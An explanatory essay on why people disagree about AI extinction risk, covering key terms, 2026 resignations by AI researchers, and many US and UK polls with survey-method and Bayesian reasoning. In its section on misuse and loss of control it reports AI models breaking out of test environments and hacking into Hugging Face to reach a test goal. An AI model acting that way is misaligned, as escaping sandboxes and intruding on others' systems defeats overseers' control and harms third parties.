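# Why people disagree about whether AI could end humanity, and how their surroundings shape their views

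## What do "extinction risk", "priority" and "prior" mean in this debate?

Extinction risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. The fear that machines could escape human control is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, recounts that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility. Until recently, few people outside research circles thought much about extinction from AI. Now many people tell pollsters that AI could end humanity, though few name it among the problems that matter most to them. Experts disagree about whether the danger is even plausible. Some of that disagreement is about the facts, and some comes from people using the same words to mean different things.

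### From one sentence to a viral resignation

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

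The organisers deliberately kept the text short. They explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to let everyone know how many experts shared that concern. But the sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so a person could sign it whether they put the chance at one in a hundred or one in two.

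Warnings also came from inside the companies. Hinton had left Google that same month so he could speak freely, and he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleague Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Some of these exits were major news, but none spread as widely as the one in September 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Sharma's.

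In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter that July asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*).

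Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put his estimate above 10 percent within the next decade and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, wrote that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported all three statements, which differ slightly. Coxon gave no probability, Hubinger gave one for a longer period, and Marks included outcomes other than extinction.

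Within days Coxon's post had passed 100 million views, and Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell". Critics answered that AI companies hype the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would suit them. Coxon replied in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. Lichtenberg thinks the post spread so widely more because of its timing than its argument, since more senior people had said much the same before. By September 2026 most Americans already opposed new data centres near their homes, and politicians had noticed.

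### Extinction, existential risk and present harms

Existential risk is a wider term than extinction risk. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies it to anything that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is one of his four classes. The others are permanent stagnation (for instance, civilisation collapses and never recovers), a technologically mature future that is dismal beyond repair, and the later ruin of a future that had begun well. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives an example of an existential catastrophe that humanity survives, in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and most future people live badly.

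Philosophers also use "extinction" in a sense few survey respondents would guess. Bostrom uses "humanity" to cover any intelligent life that began on Earth. Greaves argues that replacing *Homo sapiens* with another intelligent and sentient kind of being, even an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. In ordinary speech, extinction means that everyone is dead, and that is the sense that matters for public opinion.

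Questionnaires also group extinction with other disasters. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience at Harvard for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", wording they took from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Someone who expects humans to survive without power and someone who expects no survivors could give the same answer. "P(doom)", the informal name for a person's own probability of extinction or a comparable disaster, is equally imprecise.

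Present harms are the damage that AI does now or that people expect it to do soon, such as job loss, misinformation, surveillance and bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A young copywriter who can't find a first job because of AI has been harmed whether or not AI ever ends humanity. People can worry about both present harms and extinction. In the 2023 press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and asked governments to address the threat to human existence too.

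### Misuse and loss of control

People also disagree about who, or what, would do the harm. In misuse, people use AI to hurt others, as when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and phones her father for money. In loss of control, AI systems act against what people want without anyone telling them to. A small example occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment with limited internet access. The models got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to help them meet the test's goal, according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.

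OpenAI disclosed the break-in and paused some of its tests, so people were still in control. Experts usually reserve "loss of control" for something more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restricts the term to cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and it concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause this. But its evidence stops before December 2025, well before the July incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, repeats the conclusion but cites the earlier report as its source, so it is not an independent or more recent assessment.

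Both kinds of danger vary in scale. Misuse ranges from the cloned voice to a biological weapon that a novice builds with an AI system's help, a possibility that several developers could not rule out when they tested new models in 2025. The two kinds can also overlap. The routes to loss of control in the Singapore document include somebody deliberately releasing an AI system that acts on its own, and institutions gradually handing over decisions until nobody can take them back.

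### What a survey can measure

A pollster can ask people how worried they are, how likely they think extinction is, which problems matter most to them, and whether they would support a particular law. A person's answer to one question need not match their answers to the others. Dana, an invented respondent, runs the front desk of a dental practice in Ohio.

| What the question measures | The question | Dana's answer |
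|---|---|---|
| Worry | How worried are you that AI could wipe out humanity? | Very worried |
| Estimated probability | What is the chance that this happens in the next 50 years? | 2 percent |
| Salience | What is the most important problem facing the country? | The cost of living |
| Support for a policy | Should the law require safety tests before companies release powerful AI? | Yes, strongly |

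Dana's answers are consistent. She puts the chance of extinction at only two percent, but it frightens her because her children would die too. Her rent is a more immediate concern because it went up in March, while AI has not yet harmed her in any way that she can point to. She supports safety tests because she sees no downside to them for herself. A newspaper could truthfully describe her as terrified of AI, as nearly certain that humanity will survive it, or as preoccupied with other things, depending on which of her answers it printed.

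Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares or votes about. It is relative, because attention is limited: when voters start to care more about one issue they may care less about others, as Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their field, points out. The usual way to measure it is the question Dana answered, about the most important problem. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that this question mixes up two things, the weight a person gives an issue and the distance between what she wants and what she gets. In his model the two multiply:

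important problem = importance × problem

Dana names the issue with the highest product of weight and gap. Suppose the cost of living has a weight of 0.4 for her and a gap of 8 on a ten-point scale, for a product of 3.2. Extinction risk from AI has a weight of 0.2, and she sees a gap of 6 between the safeguards she wants and the ones that exist, for a product of 1.2. If prices settle and the cost-of-living gap shrinks to 2, its product falls to 0.8. AI could then become her answer if nothing else on her list scores higher, even though she has not changed her mind about AI. Wlezien found this kind of movement in American data from 1973 to 2000, with more people naming the economy in years when it was weak.

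Wide support can also fail to change the law. Good Authority gives the example of gun control in the United States, where a small, highly motivated minority blocks measures that majorities support.

The word "priority" in the 2023 statement fits none of these rows well. It is easy to agree that something should be a priority when you don't have to give up another priority. Before the talk at Harvard, 93 percent of the people whom Kestin and Soares surveyed agreed with the statement, but only 57 percent put the risk at 40 percent or higher. They had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so neither figure describes the public. On average, they rated their confidence in their estimates at 2.7 out of 5. These ratings help in interpreting the estimates, because people may answer "50 percent" after careful thought or because they have no idea.

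A poll can't settle whether a belief is justified. For that question, Bostrom uses probability in a stricter sense, as roughly the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. People's reported estimates may be much higher or lower than this.

### Priors and Bayes' rule

A prior is how likely a person thinks a claim is before weighing a given piece of evidence. Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising it, and it is simplest in odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The rule runs:

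posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose Ben comes home on a Tuesday, sees the kitchen light on, and wonders whether his flatmate is back early. She comes back early about one weekday in five, so his prior odds are 1 to 4. The light is on 90 percent of the time when she is in, and 15 percent of the time when she is out, because one of them forgot to turn it off. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.15, which is 6, so the posterior odds are 6 to 4, or a 60 percent chance that she is home. If they forgot the light every day, the ratio would be close to 1, and Ben would learn almost nothing from seeing it on. Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio can still reach very different posteriors if their priors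 were very different.

A second clue multiplies the odds again only if it adds new information. If a neighbour texts Ben to say that the kitchen light is on, he should stay at 60 percent. The hundred million views of Coxon's post are like the neighbour's text. Lichtenberg borrows the term "availability cascade" from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein to describe how a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. This can happen with a true warning as easily as with a false one, so the number of views is no reason to raise or lower an estimate.

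Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' agreement with him are evidence of some strength. How strong depends on how often such warnings would come from a company whose technology was safe. Someone who suspects a sales pitch will think they would come quite often, and will set the likelihood ratio near 1. The equity Coxon gave up counts against that suspicion. It counts less against the possibility that he, Hubinger and Marks are all sincere but mistaken, since they worked at the same company and probably drew on much the same information.

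It also matters which claims a likelihood ratio compares. After Soares gave the Harvard talk, 29 of the 89 people surveyed raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares report a ratio of 3,734 to 1, meaning the result is 3,734 times more probable if each change has a 29-in-35 chance of being upward than if upward and downward changes are equally likely. The ratio slightly overstates the evidence because they fitted the 29 in 35 to the data afterwards. It is still good evidence that people moved towards Soares's view, but it is no evidence that his view is right.

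### What "environment" covers

In this debate, a person's environment means the country they live in, their work, their politics, their faith, the news they follow and the people they talk to. Any of these might set a prior before the person reads anything about AI. These factors also affect which evidence the person sees and how much they trust its source. An engineer with friends at Anthropic and a union organiser who sees AI companies as advertisers could read Coxon's post and give it very different likelihood ratios.

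Surroundings can also change how salient the risk is without changing how likely people think it is. In a town fighting a data centre over electricity bills, people are already thinking about AI, so they may read a warning about extinction that they would have scrolled past a year earlier.

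## How many people think AI could end humanity?

In American polls from 2026, results ranged from about a quarter of voters calling extinction from AI likely to nearly three-quarters of adults being concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Opinion may have moved during the year, but most of the gap comes from what pollsters asked, since the question about concern is much easier to say yes to.

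### The polls of 2026

The high figure comes from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults that Quinnipiac University in Connecticut published on 30 September. The poll found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Another 25 percent had little or no concern. Asked which possibility concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. So the 73 percent probably includes many people who are thinking of misuse, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

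The low figure comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), by the American magazine The Argument. The magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. The 25 percent in the title said this but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. "Don't care" is a harsh description, since they may have found two other issues more pressing.

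A Politico poll falls in between. Public First, a London firm, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, within a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 percent called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, a total of 63 percent that news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). That title overstates the result, because respondents rated the size of a risk, and someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it.

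In the same poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26 percent thought such statements were marketing.

Two other autumn polls are often quoted alongside these, but they measure something else. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That is a fear of losing control, but the harm could be far smaller than extinction, such as an AI agent emptying somebody's savings account. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, followed on 8 October. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.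 People can want that as a precaution, without expecting a catastrophe.

Since 2023, the polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". This is the most useful question for tracking opinion over time because its wording has stayed the same. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, 18 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, 45 percent in all. 38 percent had little or no concern, and 18 percent were not sure.

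### Why 27 percent and 73 percent can both be right

The Argument and Quinnipiac polled different groups (registered voters or all adults) at different times (before or after a summer of alarming news). Even so, a single set of beliefs could produce both results. Suppose 100 people each estimate the chance that AI ends humanity. Each person says they are concerned if their estimate is at least 3 percent, calls the risk moderate if it is at least 10 percent, and calls the outcome "likely" only if it is above 50 percent.

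| People | Their estimate | Concerned that AI could threaten survival? | At least a moderate risk? | Extinction likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Under 1 percent | No | No | No |
| 10 | 5 percent | Yes | No | No |
| 36 | 20 percent | Yes | Yes | No |
| 27 | 60 percent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total answering yes | | 73 | 63 | 27 |

These 100 people reproduce the Quinnipiac, Politico and Argument results while answering every poll honestly and never changing their minds. The headlines conflict because of the 36 people in the third row, who think AI probably won't end humanity but are alarmed by a one-in-five chance that it will.

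Many other sets of estimates and thresholds would give the same totals, so we can't tell from the table what Americans privately believe. Real people also use words more loosely than these invented ones. In 2023 YouGov asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Seventy percent of Americans said nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62 percent said the same of an act of God, so at least 32 percent must have said it of both. Humanity can only be wiped out once, so those people were contradicting themselves if "likely" meant better than even odds. More plausibly, they meant that either one could well happen.

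In that survey, the figure was 44 percent for AI and 25 percent for an alien invasion. The alien figure is close to the 27 percent that The Argument found for AI three years later. The two polls used different wording and drew on different groups, so the similar figures don't mean that voters take AI only as seriously as aliens. But the alien figure suggests that a fair number of people will call almost any catastrophe somewhat likely when a pollster asks about it, so some of the 27 percent may not hold their view firmly.

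### "Could", "will" and "concerned"

The word "concerned" may explain the gap, because people can be very worried about an outcome they think is unlikely, as the invented receptionist Dana was.

But in 2023, it made hardly any difference whether pollsters asked if people were "concerned" or if they thought the outcome "likely". YouGov found that 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and 44 percent thought this at least somewhat likely. Other wordings that year changed the result much more. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports a Quinnipiac poll that made people choose between AI threatening humanity and AI helping it. Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say* relays a May Reuters/Ipsos poll that asked whether AI poses risks to humanity. *Poll* (2023), from the Miami radio station WIOD, covers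 an August poll that asked registered voters whether AI could someday threaten the human race's existence.

| What Americans told pollsters in 2023 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44 percent | YouGov |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 46 percent | YouGov |
| AI will threaten humanity (the alternative was "help") | 54 percent | The Hill |
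| AI poses risks to humanity | 61 percent | Slashdot |
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of Republicans | WIOD |

Results from a single year differ by more than 30 points. The two lowest come from questions about AI ending humanity. The highest comes from a question about whether it could someday threaten to, and a person can agree that it could while thinking it very unlikely. Quinnipiac's 2026 question has the same soft wording, "could potentially threaten", and its 73 percent is close to the 2023 result for voters. The difference between "could threaten" and "will end" probably explains more of the gap between 27 and 73 percent than the word "concerned" does.

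### The "not sure" option and the habit of agreeing

The answer choices also affect a poll's results. YouGov's April 2026 survey offered "not sure" as a choice, and 18 percent of respondents picked it. Quinnipiac's percentages leave only about 2 percent of respondents without an answer. Its release describes some replies to another question as volunteered, meaning the interviewer hadn't read them out as choices. When "not sure" isn't read out, people who would have ticked it on a screen have to pick a side or volunteer that they're unsure.

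A rough correction is to drop undecided respondents from both polls. YouGov's figure then rises from 45 percent to about 54 percent, and Quinnipiac's from 73 percent to about 74, which narrows the gap from 28 points to about 20. This assumes that undecided people would split the same way as everyone else, and they might not. Someone who has never thought about the subject may well tell an interviewer they are "somewhat concerned" because it sounds like the responsible answer.

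Many people also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. A Yahoo News poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025 may be an example. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. But Android Central reports that 61 percent of the same sample also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24 percent must therefore have expected both that AI would become too advanced to control and that it would never surpass human intelligence. Some of them probably considered each statement separately and found it plausible, although the two beliefs are compatible, since people do lose control of things less intelligent than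 they are, such as computer viruses.

A pollster can measure people's tendency to agree with any statement by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 61 percent of one half agree that AI poses risks to humanity, and 50 percent of the other half agree that it poses none. Then at least 11 percent of people would agree with whichever version they saw, and the pollster can adjust for them. The 2023 Quinnipiac poll avoided the problem by asking people to choose between "threaten" and "help", which left no statement to agree with. But a person who expected AI both to cure diseases and to endanger everyone could give only half of her opinion.

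### Questions that plant the idea

Every question so far mentions both AI and catastrophe. In *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the think tank Rethink Priorities left AI out of the question. It asked people in the United Kingdom to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. An estimated 9 percent of British adults would name AI. Climate change came first with 58 percent, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction with 42 percent and pandemics with 37 percent.

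Nine percent is too low as a count of believers, since anyone who ranked AI fourth could not include it. Still, it is far below the 40-odd percent who express concern when a pollster names AI for them, and the most natural explanation is that many of those people rarely think of it unprompted. A British poll from November 2023, during the government's AI Safety Summit, fits that explanation. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18 percent said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while half thought first of its effect on jobs, society and everyday life.

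Survey researchers call an answer that someone makes up on the spot a "pseudo-opinion". Rethink Priorities worried about these in its American survey on whether to pause some AI research. It also worried about demand effects, in which a question's wording suggests the answer the pollster wants. An earlier poll had told some respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and found between 58 and 61 percent in favour across three versions. Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" leaders had signed, explained why others disagreed, and estimated support at 51 percent. One version of the earlier poll had also mentioned opposition and still found 60 percent in favour, so it is unclear which change mattered, or whether the two samples differed. There is no comparable experiment here on extinction itself, but there is little reason to think that answers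 about extinction would be more stable.

Naming AI has a smaller effect than one might expect when the question already mentions the end of the human race. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 adult citizens in February how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race. In that survey, 41 percent were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 45 percent when YouGov named AI a month later. Logically, the first figure should be higher, because "a technology" covers nuclear weapons as well as AI. A named danger may be easier to picture than an unnamed one, or the four-point difference could be chance.

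The order of the questions may also matter. In the April survey, the extinction question was the last of the 30 that YouGov published, after people had rated their concern about deepfakes, surveillance and harmful weapons. A long list of dangers could make people anxious, or it could make extinction seem remote by comparison. To find out, a survey would have to ask the questions in random order.

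### Time limits and numbers

None of the American questions quoted above includes a date, so someone could call extinction likely whether they expect it this year or in 2700. Coxon wrote about this decade and Evan Hubinger about the next ten years, so a person could agree with the claim in The Argument's poll and still think both of them are badly wrong.

When a question does set a time limit, few people say yes. In Britain in 2023, YouGov found that between 9 and 11 percent of people thought human extinction, from any cause, was likely in their lifetime. Extinction caused by AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, so at most about one in ten Britons could consistently have thought AI would probably kill everyone in their lifetime. The share who thought extinction was likely had not grown since the year before, even though the share naming AI as a top threat to human survival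 had risen by 10 points. Britons had apparently changed their minds about what might end humanity, but not about how soon it might happen.

Quinnipiac, Public First and YouGov all asked for answers in words rather than numbers, so it's unclear exactly what respondents meant by terms like "likely" or "moderate". Greg Kestin and Nate Soares's survey at Harvard used numerical probabilities, but its respondents had come to hear about the subject, so they can't represent the public.

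Reported figures also depend on how the answers are summarized. If ten people put the chance of extinction at 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 50 percent, the average is 12.3 percent and the median, the midpoint of the ranked answers, is 2 percent. One newspaper could write that the public sees a one-in-eight chance of extinction, and another that the typical person sees a one-in-fifty chance. The two answers of 50 percent account for most of the average, so a careful pollster would publish the whole distribution.

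### Britain and the United States

Most polling on this subject is American, and few questions match closely enough to compare countries, but one British and one American question come close. The 2023 British survey asked about the top threats to human survival. YouGov reports 55 percent for nuclear war, 38 percent for climate change and 29 percent for pandemics, with AI far behind nuclear war even after its 10-point rise. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55 percent picked nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

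The two publics rank the older dangers in the same order and give each one almost the same weight. This makes it less likely that a general fear of extinction is peculiar to Americans, though it is little evidence about countries that are less alike.

### Has belief risen since 2023?

Quinnipiac's headline figure rose from 54 percent in 2023 to 73 percent in 2026, but much of that rise could come from a change in the question. In 2023 people had to say whether AI will threaten humanity or help it, while in 2026 they could say they were "somewhat concerned" that it could potentially threaten human survival. Similarly worded questions show no rise, since about three-quarters of voters already said in August 2023 that AI could someday threaten the human race's existence.

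The repeated YouGov question is a better guide. In 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* summarises a survey of 1,110 adults, conducted between 27 November and 3 December 2024, which used the same wording and found 36 percent. By April 2026 the figure had risen to 45 percent.

Samples of about 1,100 people produce some movement by luck alone. The margin of error for the April 2026 survey was 3.8 points, and if the 2024 survey had about the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is:

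√(3.8² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.4 points

The earlier fall of 10 points and the rise of 9 points from late 2024 to spring 2026 are both larger than that, so both are probably real. The one-point difference between 2023 and April 2026 is too small to show a change. The share of Americans who worried that AI would end the human race fell and then returned to about its 2023 level, while AI systems went from writing passable essays to doing days of skilled work on their own.

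General concern about AI followed a similar path, but without the dip. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, though its question doesn't mention extinction. The share more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. It rose to 52 percent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and was 52 percent again in the last week of June 2026, despite three more years of progress in AI.

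### Did the September 2026 warnings change minds?

The Politico poll was taken shortly after Coxon's resignation and the statements that followed, but it can't show on its own whether opinion changed. To measure the effect of those events, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before 8 September and again shortly after.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 80 percent of Americans were concerned about AI, 38 percent of them very concerned. September's figure of 73 percent doesn't show that concern fell, because the March question was about AI in general and the September question was about human survival. Both polls asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53 percent expected more harm, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed from March. This is weak evidence that warnings about extinction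 had no effect, because such warnings needn't change what people think about the AI they use every day.

General worry about AI probably rose in both the United States and Britain in September 2026, but it is less certain that more people came to expect extinction. YouGov published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) after a survey for *The Economist* on 18 to 21 September. In Britain, it published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after what it described as a week of warnings about the technology. Both articles concern the risks or impact of AI broadly.

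Concern that AI could end the human race has also risen among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42 percent when the same question was asked in 2023, while conservatives' views barely changed. Unless moderates became much less concerned, the national figure must also have risen above its 2023 level. The comparison doesn't show when concern rose, however. Some of the increase may have come before the warnings, for instance in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

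A rise in worry doesn't always last. In 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. By the end of 2024, the share of Americans worried that AI could end the human race had fallen by ten percentage points.

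## Which problems do people put ahead of it?

American voters in 2026 put the cost of living, health care and the war with Iran well ahead of AI. When pollsters ask what might end humanity, far more people pick nuclear war than AI. And when they ask about the harms of AI, more people worry about job loss than about AI "going rogue".

### AI against other public issues

In autumn 2026, before Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November, pollsters asked what would decide their votes. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led in Gallup's October survey. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" and half said the same of health care. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found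 that 84 percent of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote.

In the AP Voter Poll, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the single most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). All other issues, including AI, accounted for the remaining roughly 3 in 10.

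EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, in which 85 percent named the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran and 35 percent AI. These figures add up to 337 percent, so the average person named more than three issues. Because people could name many issues, those who named AI did not have to put it ahead of anything else.

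Far fewer people choose AI when they can pick only one or two issues. In The Argument's poll from late May and early June, 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1 percent of the 1,500 likely voters surveyed in May named AI as the one issue that Congress should make a top priority. October's figure of 35 percent may be higher partly because AI became a higher priority after the break-in by OpenAI's models and Jacob Coxon's resignation, but the number of issues people could pick probably matters more.

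Congressional staffers have a similar view of voters' priorities. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior staffers guessed which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Among them, 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent named AI or data centres.

These rankings may understate how much AI matters to voters, since people may describe a worry about AI as a worry about something else. A bookkeeper who fears that software will replace her might well name "the economy" as her main concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable. They draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health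 and unemployment.

Voters give data centres a higher priority than AI in general. EconoTimes reports that 30 percent of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote, compared with 47 percent for Iran. Lange's *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (2026) reports that 42 percent of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll called limiting data-centre construction very important or the most important issue. Voters can oppose a data centre without worrying about extinction, for example because of their electricity bills. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also describes growing concern about AI's effects on the environment.

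### Do people who expect extinction care more about AI?

Even among voters who think AI will probably kill everyone, few seem to rank it as a top issue. In The Argument's numbers, 27 percent of voters called extinction likely, but 25 percent did so without putting AI in their top two issues. That leaves only 2 percent who called extinction likely and put AI in their top two. The rest of the table is calculated from the 6 percent of all voters who ranked AI highly.

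| Out of 100 voters | AI in their top two issues | AI not in their top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Did not call it likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 2 in 27 believers (7 percent) ranked AI highly, compared with 4 in 73 of everyone else (5.5 percent) and 6 percent of all voters. The top left cell of the table has 2 people, and we would expect 1.6 (6 percent of the 27 believers) if belief had no connection with priority.

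The 2 is only approximate because it is the difference between two rounded numbers. The 27 could be anything from 26.5 to 27.5 and the 25 anything from 24.5 to 25.5, so the true difference lies between 1 and 3. The share of believers who rank AI highly could then be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent. Believers might be less likely than other voters to make AI a priority, or more than twice as likely. Even at 11 percent, almost nine in ten believers left AI out of their top two.

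Most of the people who rank AI highly seem to have reasons other than extinction. Four of the six in the table didn't call extinction likely. Some of those four may still be alarmed by a smaller chance of it, but others are probably thinking about jobs, schools or data centres. The two who did call it likely may be thinking about those things too, because the question was about AI as a whole.

### AI against other ways for humanity to end

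In August 2025, YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI came fifth with 16 percent, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. AI was one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis, and five ahead of the bees dying out.

This sort of question separates firm beliefs from loose ones better than asking about each danger in turn, as YouGov did in 2023.

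| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely (2023) | Among the three likeliest (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 70 percent | 55 percent |
| AI | 44 percent | 16 percent |
| Alien invasion | 25 percent | 2 percent |

When people had to choose, nuclear war kept about four-fifths of its share, AI a little over a third and aliens less than a tenth. The surveys are two years apart and their wording differs, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that many people who say AI is likely to cause human extinction believe it only weakly, though much more strongly than people believe that aliens will invade.

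In an earlier poll, from April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults for the single most likely cause of extinction. It estimated that 42 percent of the population would say nuclear war and 4 percent AI, which also came behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics. The difference between that 4 percent and YouGov's 16 percent doesn't show that fear grew, because only YouGov's poll counted people who put AI second or third.

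People can also rank AI below other threats and still give it a high chance of ending humanity. Suppose a man gives nuclear war a 30 percent chance of ending humanity, climate change 20 percent, a pandemic 15 percent and AI 10 percent. AI wouldn't be among his top three threats, but his estimate for it is close to the one Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave for the next decade, which made headlines.

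Nuclear war, the top cause of extinction, isn't among the issues that led the autumn polls either. The war with Iran is among them, and Donald Trump defended it as a way to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but fuel prices have also surged since it began. So people may rank extinction from AI low more because it is an extinction risk than because it involves AI. Whether they are right to rank it so low depends on the arguments for putting it first.

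### Extinction against other harms from AI

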